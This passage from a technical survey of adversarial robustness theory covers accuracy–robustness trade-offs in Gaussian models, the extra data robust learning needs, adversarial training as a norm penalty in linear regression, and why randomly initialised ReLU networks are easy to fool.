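The proof uses an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η against the label, which gives the weak features the distribution they have in the other class. On clean data, x₁ conflicts with the weak features when x₁ is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − p of inputs. An accurate classifier has to follow the weak features on these inputs. After the attack, they conflict in the share p of inputs where x₁ is right. These inputs have the same distribution as clean inputs from the other class with a wrong x₁, so the classifier follows the weak features again and is now wrong.

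To get the bound, let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ and the weak features agree, and b its error rate where they conflict. The standard error is pa + (1 − p)b. The attack swaps the two cases and turns errors into correct answers, so the accuracy under attack is (1 − p)a + pb. Since p is at least ½, each term in this sum is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the standard error.

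With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The optimal classifier for clean data combines x₁ with the weak features and has 99.95% standard accuracy, but its accuracy under the same attack is about 0.6%. Unlimited data would not help, because this classifier already uses full knowledge of the distribution.

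One objection is that Tsipras and colleagues built the trade-off into the distribution. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier using x₁ alone would be perfectly accurate and robust, and the theorem would impose no limit. The result also requires a perturbation budget large enough to swap the weak features of the two classes. The theorem proves that a trade-off can come from the data alone, but experiments are needed to determine whether real data resemble the model.

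A second theorem shows that, for η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, a linear SVM with a weight vector of length 1 that minimizes the usual loss over the whole distribution has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Minimizing the loss under attack instead puts all the weight on x₁, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker reduce that margin by ε, which is twice as much.

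By the same reasoning, a feature in real data should help a robust linear classifier only if its correlation with the label, |E[y·x_i]|, is at least roughly ε. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on 5s and 7s from MNIST. The ordinary linear classifier put weight even on weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one put none on pixels whose correlation was below a cutoff. They also trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier, and adding pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. However, some of the weak correlations may be chance patterns in a finite training set, which would not help on new data.

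Deep networks show a similar trade-off. Adversarial training with ε = 8/255 lowered a ResNet's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9%. This result fits the model, but it could also happen if robust classifiers were harder to learn.

### The data's metric and the attacker's norm

Which features count as robust depends on the norm used to limit the attacker. In the example above, the average of the weak features is more robust than x₁ under the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget just over 1 can reverse x₁ on every input, but can lower the averaging classifier's accuracy only to about 97.7%. The ℓ∞ attack that defeated averaging had an ℓ2 length of 6, about six times this budget.

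Ilyas and colleagues study this dependence in a model with two Gaussian classes, where x has mean yμ and covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is

sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

and its weight vector is Σ⁻¹μ. It divides each direction's mean by its variance, so it is very sensitive to directions in which the data vary little. The natural measure of a change δ is then the Mahalanobis length, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which counts a change in units of the data's own spread. An ℓ2 attacker pays the same for a step in any direction. The attacker therefore gains most where a step that is short in the ℓ2 norm is long in the data's metric.

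In a two-dimensional example, the coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01 and means 2y and 0.2y, so each alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best classifier has weights (2, 20) and 99.8% accuracy, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 reduces its accuracy to 49%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate still has 94.5% accuracy under the same attack. The best classifier is fragile because it relies on the second coordinate, which is as informative as the first.

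Ilyas and colleagues also calculate how much an attack raises the Gaussian model's loss, its negative log-likelihood. Their attacker can choose any perturbation but pays a penalty for its length, set by a constant C. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of Σ and every Cλ_i is above 1, the increase is

Σ_i [(Cλ_i/(Cλ_i − 1))² − 1]

With C = 200, the direction with variance 1 contributes 0.01 and the direction with variance 0.01 contributes 3. If both variances were 0.505, with the same total, their contributions would sum to only 0.04. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, that is, when the data's metric matches the ℓ2 norm up to scale.

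The formula does not contain μ, so its implications for classification are limited. A low-variance direction with the same mean in both classes raises the loss under attack, even though the best classifier ignores it. The mismatch causes misclassification only when a low-variance direction also helps separate the classes, as in the two-dimensional example.

Training against an ℓ2 attacker leaves the learned mean unchanged and replaces Σ with

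Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ goes to zero with the budget. Setting 1/λ = 0.1 in the example raises the large variance only from 1 to 1.19, but the small one from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights change from (2, 20) to about (1.7, 1.5). Standard accuracy falls to 98.5%, and accuracy at a budget of 0.4 rises to 94.9%.

Robustness reduces accuracy in this example, but Ilyas and colleagues also describe distributions where a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate, yet standard training still finds an accurate but fragile one. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) work out when a regression model can be robust without losing accuracy, for any covariance and attack norm.

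### How much data robustness needs

A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The classes have means ±θ, where θ has length √d, and independent noise in each coordinate with standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

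One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, with weights ŵ = yx. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is ±1, and σ = 5. On new inputs, the score favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so accuracy is above 99.9%. But the entries of ŵ are mostly noise. Their average absolute value is about 4.1, so ‖ŵ‖₁ is roughly 40,700. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore move the score by about 20,300, which is enough to flip nearly every prediction.

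Averaging yx over 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. This noise mostly cancels in the clean score, but an attacker can make it add up. With less noise, the average score stays near 10,000, but the same attacker can move it by only about 5,800, and the classifier gets nearly every attacked input right.

Schmidt and colleagues show that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 1% robust error when the perturbation budget ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. When θ is random and σ is proportional to d^(1/4), no learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples can beat chance under attack by more than a vanishing term. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data as standard learning, up to a factor of log d.

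The lower bound comes from an attacker who has seen the training data. The attacker computes z, the best estimate of θ given the examples, then subtracts it from inputs in the positive class and adds it to inputs in the negative class. This removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between the classes, so no classifier trained on them can do better than chance on the perturbed inputs. With too few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so the perturbations are within the allowed size. The same two perturbations work against every learning algorithm, which is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models.

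More data solves the problem in this model, but not in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. At least part of the difficulty on CIFAR-10 is generalization, since Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit the training set even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

The amount of data needed also depends on the feature map. In another model from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees slightly more often than not with its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, first rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. On MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white, a fixed thresholding layer gave networks close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. It made no significant difference on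 CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not nearly binary.

### Are natural image classes separated?

If images of different classes are far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Restricted ImageNet in the table is a subset of ImageNet.

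| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

After Yang and colleagues exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, all the distances exceed 2ε. They then prove that if the classes as a whole are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

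Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their assumption does not hold for the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the Gaussian classes overlap and x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods, particularly their poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, their most robust network correctly classified about 91% of attacked training images but only 49% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, raised the test figure to 52%.

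Yang and colleagues point out, however, that the theorem is about whole distributions, while the measurements are about samples. Dohmatob and Bietti, replying to a later paper that also took real datasets to be well separated, argue that these datasets look that way because sample size is limited. Some cats, such as Siamese cats, look like dogs, but a dataset may contain few such cats.

The Gaussian model supports this reply. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, any two examples from opposite classes differ by independent noise in 10,000 coordinates. The largest of those differences is almost certain to exceed 4 for every pair. That is more than 30 times 2ε = 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the separation test. Yet no classifier for this distribution can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.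 Large distances between high-dimensional samples are therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists. They do not show that image classes overlap either, so the dispute remains open for natural images.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Ilyas and colleagues have more direct evidence about images. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

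| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the target class is random, the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its new label. If the original class determines the target instead, the visible content predicts the new label in training but leads to wrong predictions at test time. Accuracy well above chance in both cases suggests that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the correct labels of ordinary images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that some of the accuracy with random targets comes from robust features that the perturbations also shift slightly. That does not explain the accuracy when the original class sets the target, because the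 robust features then predict the wrong class.

Another objection is that the new networks merely copy the network that produced the perturbations. In their response to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. They accept that it learns the old network's features, as their hypothesis predicts.

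Some adversarial examples contain no useful non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and training on them does not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and do not claim that useful non-robust features cause every adversarial example. Removing those features from the data would therefore not guarantee robustness.

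It is also unclear how generally useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined whether a model could learn good representations from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later work found that non-robust features do well in supervised learning but poorly in transfer to new tasks and in self-supervised learning, where a model trains without labels. This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because a feature only has to correlate with one set of labels to count as useful.

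## Accuracy against robustness in linear regression

In the classification models of Tsipras and colleagues and of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust. Linear regression is a good setting for measuring how much, because the worst perturbation of each input has a closed form, so a model's adversarial risk is an explicit function of its coefficients.

### The adversarial risk formula

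Suppose the d input coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the label is y = β·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², where β holds the true coefficients. A linear predictor θ makes the error e = y − θ·x. This error is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is the standard risk:

SR = σ² + ‖θ − β‖²

Norms without a subscript are ℓ2 norms. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ in either direction, and picks the direction that makes the error larger. The worst squared error is therefore (|e| + ε‖θ‖)². The average of |e| is √(2/π)·√SR, so expanding the square and averaging gives the adversarial risk:

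AR = SR + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖√SR + ε²‖θ‖²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) uses this formula to find the best attainable trade-off between the two risks. The true coefficients β minimize SR, while shorter coefficient vectors limit how much an attacker can change the prediction. Since the inputs vary equally in all directions, turning θ away from β can only increase both risks, so the best predictor for any weighting of the two is a shrunken copy of β.

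Take ‖β‖ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.5:

| θ as a fraction of β | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.899 |
| 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.829 |
| 0.8 | 0.290 | 0.794 |
| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.845 |
| 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

Shrinking the coefficients by 10% adds only 0.01 to the standard risk and takes 0.07 off the adversarial risk, because the standard risk is flat around its minimum, while the adversarial risk is still falling there. The adversarial risk is lowest when the coefficients are about 0.73 of their original size, and shrinking them further makes both risks worse. The best attainable tradeoff curve therefore covers coefficients from their original size down to 0.73 of it, and no amount of data or computation can improve on that curve.

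Like the perfect classifier described earlier, the true coefficients look fragile here only because the definition of risk holds the label fixed when the input is perturbed. If the attacker may use only perturbations that leave β·x unchanged, called consistent perturbations, the true coefficients have no extra risk under attack, and the trade-off disappears when β is known. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies the same restriction for classifiers.

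### Adversarial training with limited data

A learner who doesn't know β can minimize the average worst-case error on n training examples. Javanmard and colleagues calculate the result in the limit where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. They rely mainly on the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces an optimization problem containing a random n × d matrix with one containing only two random vectors. That problem reduces to one in five scalar variables, whose solution gives both risks. The predictions closely match simulations with d = 1,000.

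Varying the training budget while keeping the attacker's test-time budget fixed gives a second trade-off curve. This curve lies above the best attainable one when data are limited and approaches it as n/d grows. With enough data per dimension, adversarial training can get close to any point on the best curve if the training budget is chosen correctly.

The trade-off can reverse when data is scarce. Javanmard and colleagues find that when n is smaller than d, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the standard risk as well. Ordinary least squares fits the noise in this regime, and adversarial training reduces the overfitting by shrinking the coefficients. The benefit fades as n/d rises above 1. At n/d = 10, the standard risk barely changes for the smallest budgets, then rises as the budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in neural networks, where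 adversarial training improved standard accuracy only when there were few training examples.

Adversarial training also changes the double descent curve. In ordinary least squares, the standard risk peaks when d is close to n, where the model can only just fit every label, and falls again as d grows. Under adversarial training, the peak moves to larger values of d/n as the budget increases.

These results describe the minimizer of the training loss, regardless of how the optimizer reaches it. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) analyses the trajectory of stochastic gradient descent during training.

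### What changes in classification

In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) extend the approach to two Gaussian classes with any covariance and to attacks in any ℓp norm. They find a threshold for n/d below which the training data are almost certainly robustly separable and above which they almost certainly are not. Data are robustly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack.

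The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy depends on both the threshold and the norm:

| | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly separable data | no effect | lowers accuracy |
| Data that are not robustly separable | raises accuracy | raises it, then lowers it as ε grows |

On separable data, training ends up at the classifier with the largest worst-case margin. If θ has length 1, an ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin of every example by exactly ε, whatever the direction of θ. The attack therefore doesn't change which classifier has the largest worst-case margin, which explains the "no effect" entry. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε‖θ‖₁, which depends on the direction of θ, so the attack can change which classifier training selects. A trade-off measured under one norm therefore need not appear under another. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what the best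 possible trade-off is when n/d is fixed.

### When the trade-off disappears

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Dohmatob and Scetbon allow for this by giving the inputs an arbitrary covariance Σ, and they also allow any attack norm. The risk formula keeps its form, with the dual norm of θ in place of its length. The middle term is awkward to work with, but dropping it reduces the adversarial risk by at most a factor of about 1.8. What remains is the standard risk plus ε² times the squared dual norm. For ℓ2 attacks, the minimizer is

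θ = (Σ + ε²I)⁻¹Σβ

This is ridge regression, which penalizes ‖θ‖², applied to the true coefficients with penalty weight ε². In the example above, it multiplies β by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and has an adversarial risk of 0.794, within 1% of the best possible 0.787.

Whether accuracy and robustness conflict then depends on how fast the coefficients decay. Suppose the k-th principal direction of the inputs, ordered by variance, has variance k⁻ᵃ, with a > 1, and the true squared coefficient along it is k⁻ᵇ. (Theorists use the same power laws to approximate some wide networks in the kernel regime.) The variance of the label is the sum of k⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾, which stays bounded as d grows. The amount an attacker can change the prediction grows with ‖β‖², the sum of k⁻ᵇ, which stays bounded only if b > 1. Accurate models are therefore also robust above a phase transition at b = 1. At or below it, the true coefficients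 include many low-variance directions that barely affect predictions on typical inputs but let an attacker change them a great deal.

A noiseless example with a = 2, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 shows how large the difference can be. The inputs have a typical length of about 1.28, so the attacker can change them by roughly 4%. If b = 2, the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.004, compared with a label variance of about 1.1. If b = 0, every coefficient is 1 and ‖β‖ = 100, so the attacker can shift the prediction by 5, nearly four standard deviations of the label, and the adversarial risk is 25. Coefficients from the ridge formula reduce this risk to about 0.14 by suppressing the directions beyond roughly the twentieth, and raise the standard risk from zero to 0.04, about 2% of the label's variance. A robust and fairly accurate model therefore exists, but an estimator that converges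 to the true coefficients moves away from it as it gets more data.

The same thing can happen when the inputs vary equally in all directions, if the attacker uses the ℓ∞ norm. If the k-th coefficient is 1/k, the sum of the coefficients grows like log d while the sum of their squares stays bounded. With d = 10,000, no noise and ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk of the true coefficients is 0.96. Keeping only the 20 largest coefficients reduces it to 0.30 but raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.05.

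These theorems ignore constant factors, so the earlier improvement from 0.90 to 0.79 is too small to count as a trade-off by their definition. The theorems are therefore consistent with the curve of Javanmard and colleagues. They also compare all linear models and don't cover how to learn a good one from a finite sample.

### Interpolation without label noise

Fitting noisy labels exactly is a weakness because the model also fits the noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that exact fitting can reduce robustness even when every label is correct.

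Their regression model has independent Gaussian inputs, labels y = β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, and more dimensions than examples. The attacker may use only consistent ℓ2 perturbations, so β has zero risk under attack and the population trade-off discussed above does not arise. Without noise, the minimum-norm exact fit, which gradient descent reaches when started from zero, is the projection of β onto the space spanned by the n training inputs.

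The projection is too short, and it also points in the wrong direction. Its component along β is about n/d, and its component perpendicular to β has a squared length of about (n/d)(1 − n/d). A consistent attacker can exploit only the perpendicular component. If P is its squared length, the adversarial risk is

AR = SR + 2√(2/π)·ε√(P·SR) + ε²P

Ridge regression shrinks the perpendicular component quickly and the useful component more slowly. The standard risk weights the squared errors in the two components equally, so without noise the best ridge penalty for it is zero. The adversarial risk puts extra weight on the perpendicular error, so a positive penalty can be better. With d/n = 4 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives:

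| | Standard risk | P | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.750 | 0.188 | 1.019 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.817 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Predicting zero everywhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this case, the exact fit does worse under attack than a model that ignores its input. Ridge does only modestly better because none of these predictors can do well with a quarter as many examples as dimensions.

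Donhauser and colleagues find the same effect in adversarially trained logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks. Weakening the ridge penalty kept raising both risks even after the classifier got every attacked training example right, and training for too long had a similar effect. Researchers call this robust overfitting. One possible cause was the training attack, since a perturbation can move an input across the true boundary and so give it a wrong label. At ε = 0.1 this can happen to about 8% of the inputs. But the overfitting persisted when they trained only on consistent perturbations, which don't cross the true boundary, so wrong labels can't be the only cause.

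They conjecture that the penalty works by keeping the classifier sparse. In their model, only one coordinate determines the label. To enlarge the smallest margin in the training set, the classifier has to spread weight over many irrelevant coordinates, which increases ‖θ‖₁ relative to ‖θ‖₂ and helps an ℓ∞ attacker. Consistent with this conjecture, flipping some of the training labels made robust separation impossible, and the unpenalized classifier became more robust. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better than flipping labels.

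These results cover only the interpolating models that gradient descent tends to find. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that earlier theory didn't rule out that some other interpolating method is more robust. It addresses this by bounding the adversarial risk of every interpolating estimator in nonparametric regression, where the true function need not be linear.

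### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

The closed form for the worst error also simplifies the training loss. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from

(1/n) Σ_i (|y_i − θ·x_i| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. Expanding the square gives the ordinary mean squared error, plus ε²‖θ‖_q², plus 2ε‖θ‖_q times the mean absolute error. Adversarial training of a linear model is thus ordinary regression with a penalty on the dual norm. An ℓ2 attacker produces something close to ridge regression. An ℓ∞ attacker produces something close to the Lasso, which penalizes ‖θ‖₁ and sets many coefficients to zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 input variables, the coefficients from the Lasso and from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable as the strength of the penalty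 varied.

Adversarial training differs from both methods because its objective includes the product of the norm and the mean absolute error. This helps in practice, since a good Lasso penalty has to grow with the noise level, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, noisier labels increase the mean absolute error, which strengthens the penalty automatically. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ adversarial training with a budget that doesn't depend on the noise level.

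Another difference is that adversarial training can fit the labels exactly even though it penalizes the norm. Consider a single example with ‖x‖ = 1 and y = 1, an ℓ2 attacker, and θ = cx. For c between 0 and 1, the worst error is

(1 − c) + εc = 1 − (1 − ε)c

The best choice is c = 1, an exact fit, if ε < 1, and c = 0 if ε > 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives c = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches an exact fit only as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the same switch occurs with n examples whenever the inputs are linearly independent and d > n. The interpolating model with the smallest dual norm minimizes the adversarial loss for budgets up to a threshold but not above it.

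The threshold can be surprisingly high. If the inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random inputs are when d is much larger than n, the ℓ2 threshold is roughly √(d/n) times the root-mean-square label, divided by the largest absolute label. With d = 10,000, n = 100 and Gaussian labels, that comes to between 3 and 4, or 3–4% of an input's length. Adversarial training with any smaller ℓ2 budget gives the same model as ordinary gradient descent from zero. (At a fixed d/n the threshold falls slowly as n grows, because the largest label grows, so it should vanish in the limit that Javanmard and colleagues study.)

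This qualifies a remark by Donhauser and colleagues that ℓ2 adversarial training prevents interpolation in linear regression. They mean that the adversarial loss cannot reach zero, which is true because the attacker can always move the prediction of a nonzero model. But the model that minimizes this loss may still fit every clean label. When the attack budget is below the threshold, it is the same interpolating model whose robustness they criticize. A learner who wants the benefit of a ridge penalty therefore has to train with a larger budget or add the penalty explicitly.

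Recent work applies the link between adversarial training and regularization to other problems. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) uses it for regression against an adversary who can alter the whole data distribution, and *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) uses it for kernel models.

### When the optimizer favours the wrong norm

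A small coefficient norm protects a linear model only if that norm determines how much an attack can change the prediction. Gradient descent on the squared error keeps the ℓ2 norm small, but the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on ‖θ‖₁, which can be as large as √d·‖θ‖₂. Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a bound on the extra error under attack that grows with √d when the norms don't match. This helps explain why studies disagree about whether adding features to a linear model makes it more robust. When the norms matched in Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations, the minimum-norm model became more robust as features were added, whereas earlier work on minimum-ℓ2-norm models under ℓ∞ attacks had found the opposite.

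In regression, ℓ∞ adversarial training removes the mismatch because its loss contains ‖θ‖₁, and any optimizer that reaches the minimum gets the benefit. In classification it may not, because once the training data are robustly separable, many classifiers label every attacked example correctly, and scaling up any of them pushes the exponential loss towards zero. The optimizer then determines which of these classifiers training approaches.

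Steepest descent is a family of methods that measure the size of each step in a chosen norm. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove that, with very small steps on robustly separable data, these methods converge in direction to the classifier with the smallest value of that norm among those that classify every attacked example with a fixed margin. Ordinary gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, corresponds to the ℓ1 norm and so matches an ℓ∞ attacker.

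But matching the attacker isn't always best. Tsilivis and colleagues compare bounds on the robust test error of classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm and those with a small ℓ2 norm, assuming that some linear classifier labels all the data robustly. In the table, a sparse vector has about k nonzero entries and a dense vector has about d, with all nonzero entries of order 1. The attacker uses the ℓ∞ norm. The table omits constants and a common factor of 1/√n from the bounds.

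| True weights | Inputs | Bound for small ℓ1 norm | Bound for small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |
| sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |

When the true weights and the inputs are both sparse, the two bounds are similar without an attack, but the gap between them grows quickly with ε. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, the attack adds 10ε to the ℓ1 bound and about 316ε to the ℓ2 bound. When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is smaller even though the attacker uses the ℓ∞ norm. These are upper bounds, so they can suggest but not prove which method should generalize better. In simulations with Gaussian data, the methods generalized about equally well without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent had a much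 larger gap between robust training and test accuracy than coordinate descent.

A model's parameterization can also change the preferred norm. Tsilivis and colleagues write each weight of a linear classifier as u² − v² and run gradient descent on u and v. This "diagonal network" can represent the same functions as the original classifier, but in the same simulations gradient descent found solutions that were much more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They also varied the training algorithm for deep networks on image classification, and found evidence that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as the perturbations get larger.

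## Networks at and near their random starting weights

A network is already vulnerable to adversarial examples at its random starting weights. Lazy training keeps the weights close to those values, so the trained network can remain vulnerable whatever data it learns from.

### Why a random network is easy to fool

A two-layer ReLU network with width m computes f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s σ(w_s·x), where σ(t) = max(0, t). Each a_s is +1 or −1 at random, and each w_s has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1. If ‖x‖ = 1, every w_s·x also has variance 1, so the sum has m terms of order 1 with random signs. Dividing by √m gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.7 at any width.

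The input gradient is (1/√m) Σ_s a_s σ′(w_s·x) w_s, a sum with random signs over the neurons that are on, which is about half of them. Its component in any direction has variance ½, so its length is about √(d/2). A ReLU network satisfies f(x) = x·∇f(x), so the output is the gradient's component along x and also has variance ½. The gradient is therefore about √d times as large as the output.

At d = 784, the gradient has length 20 and a typical output is about 0.7. If the network were linear near x, a step of length 1/√d ≈ 0.036, or 3.6% of the input's length, would bring such an output to zero.

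The estimate is accurate only if the gradient barely changes along the perturbation. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when neurons switch on or off. At d = 784, a perturbation of length 1/√d in a fixed direction perpendicular to x switches about 1.1% of the neurons, which changes the gradient by a vector of length 3, or about 15% of the gradient's length. This relative change shrinks like d^(−1/4) as d grows. But an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so a proof has to bound the change in every direction at once. Most of the work in proving the theorems below goes into that bound.

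A random network classifies no better than chance, so it has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. The theorems show only that a small change to the input flips the sign of the network's output.

### From narrow networks to any width

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to deep networks. They assumed that the starting weights have the standard variance, 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and that ReLUs pass half of their inputs, independently of the weights.

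The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. In a fully connected network with d input pixels and hidden widths d₁, …, d_ℓ, each pixel has d₁⋯d_ℓ paths to the output, and the mean square of each path's contribution is of order 1/(d·d₁⋯d_ℓ). The hidden widths cancel in the sum, so each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d, and the absolute values of all d derivatives add up to about √d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε therefore changes the output by order ε√d, regardless of the number of layers or their widths. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because they kept the average weight fixed, whereas standard starting weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

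The same scaling holds for convolutional networks, although average pooling reduces the gradients. The theorem does not cover residual connections. It also concerns only the gradient, so it does not prove that a small step changes the predicted class.

Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that ReLU networks with random weights are usually vulnerable to such perturbations when each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack takes several gradient steps. They conjectured that the restriction on width was unnecessary.

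*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) removed most of the restriction for two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough. For smooth activations, the theorem covers nearly all widths up to exponential in d. For ReLU, it covers widths from about d·log²d to exp(d^0.24), which leaves a gap around m = d and does not cover exponentially wide networks.

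They also note that one direction, v = Σ_s a_s w_s, works for every input to a random ReLU network, because σ′(t) is ½ plus or minus ½ and so half of each neuron's contribution to the gradient does not depend on x. These halves add up to a vector along v with length ½√d, compared with √(d/2) for the whole gradient. To have the same effect, a step along v must therefore be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient, or 5% of the input's length at d = 784. A step along v raises the output at nearly every input, and a step along −v lowers it. A random ReLU network thus shares some of the weakness of a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

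In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that one gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example at any fixed depth, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They write the change in the gradient as a sum over layers. Each term combines the gradient up to that layer, the neurons that switch on or off there, and the gradient from there to the output. When a perturbation reaches a given layer, the narrowest earlier layer limits how many directions it can move in, so the proof only has to control that many directions.

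The required sizes are far from practical. For one hidden layer, the proof assumes that all widths, including d, are at least the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest width. With the constants set to 1 and all widths equal, this requires more than 10^780 dimensions.

Bartlett and colleagues also show that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can be nearly constant over inputs of a given length and therefore have no adversarial examples.

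Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on width and allowed a broad class of activations. They worked out the joint distribution of the network's outputs before and after the step, instead of proving that the network is nearly linear around x.

### Does the dependence on dimension survive training?

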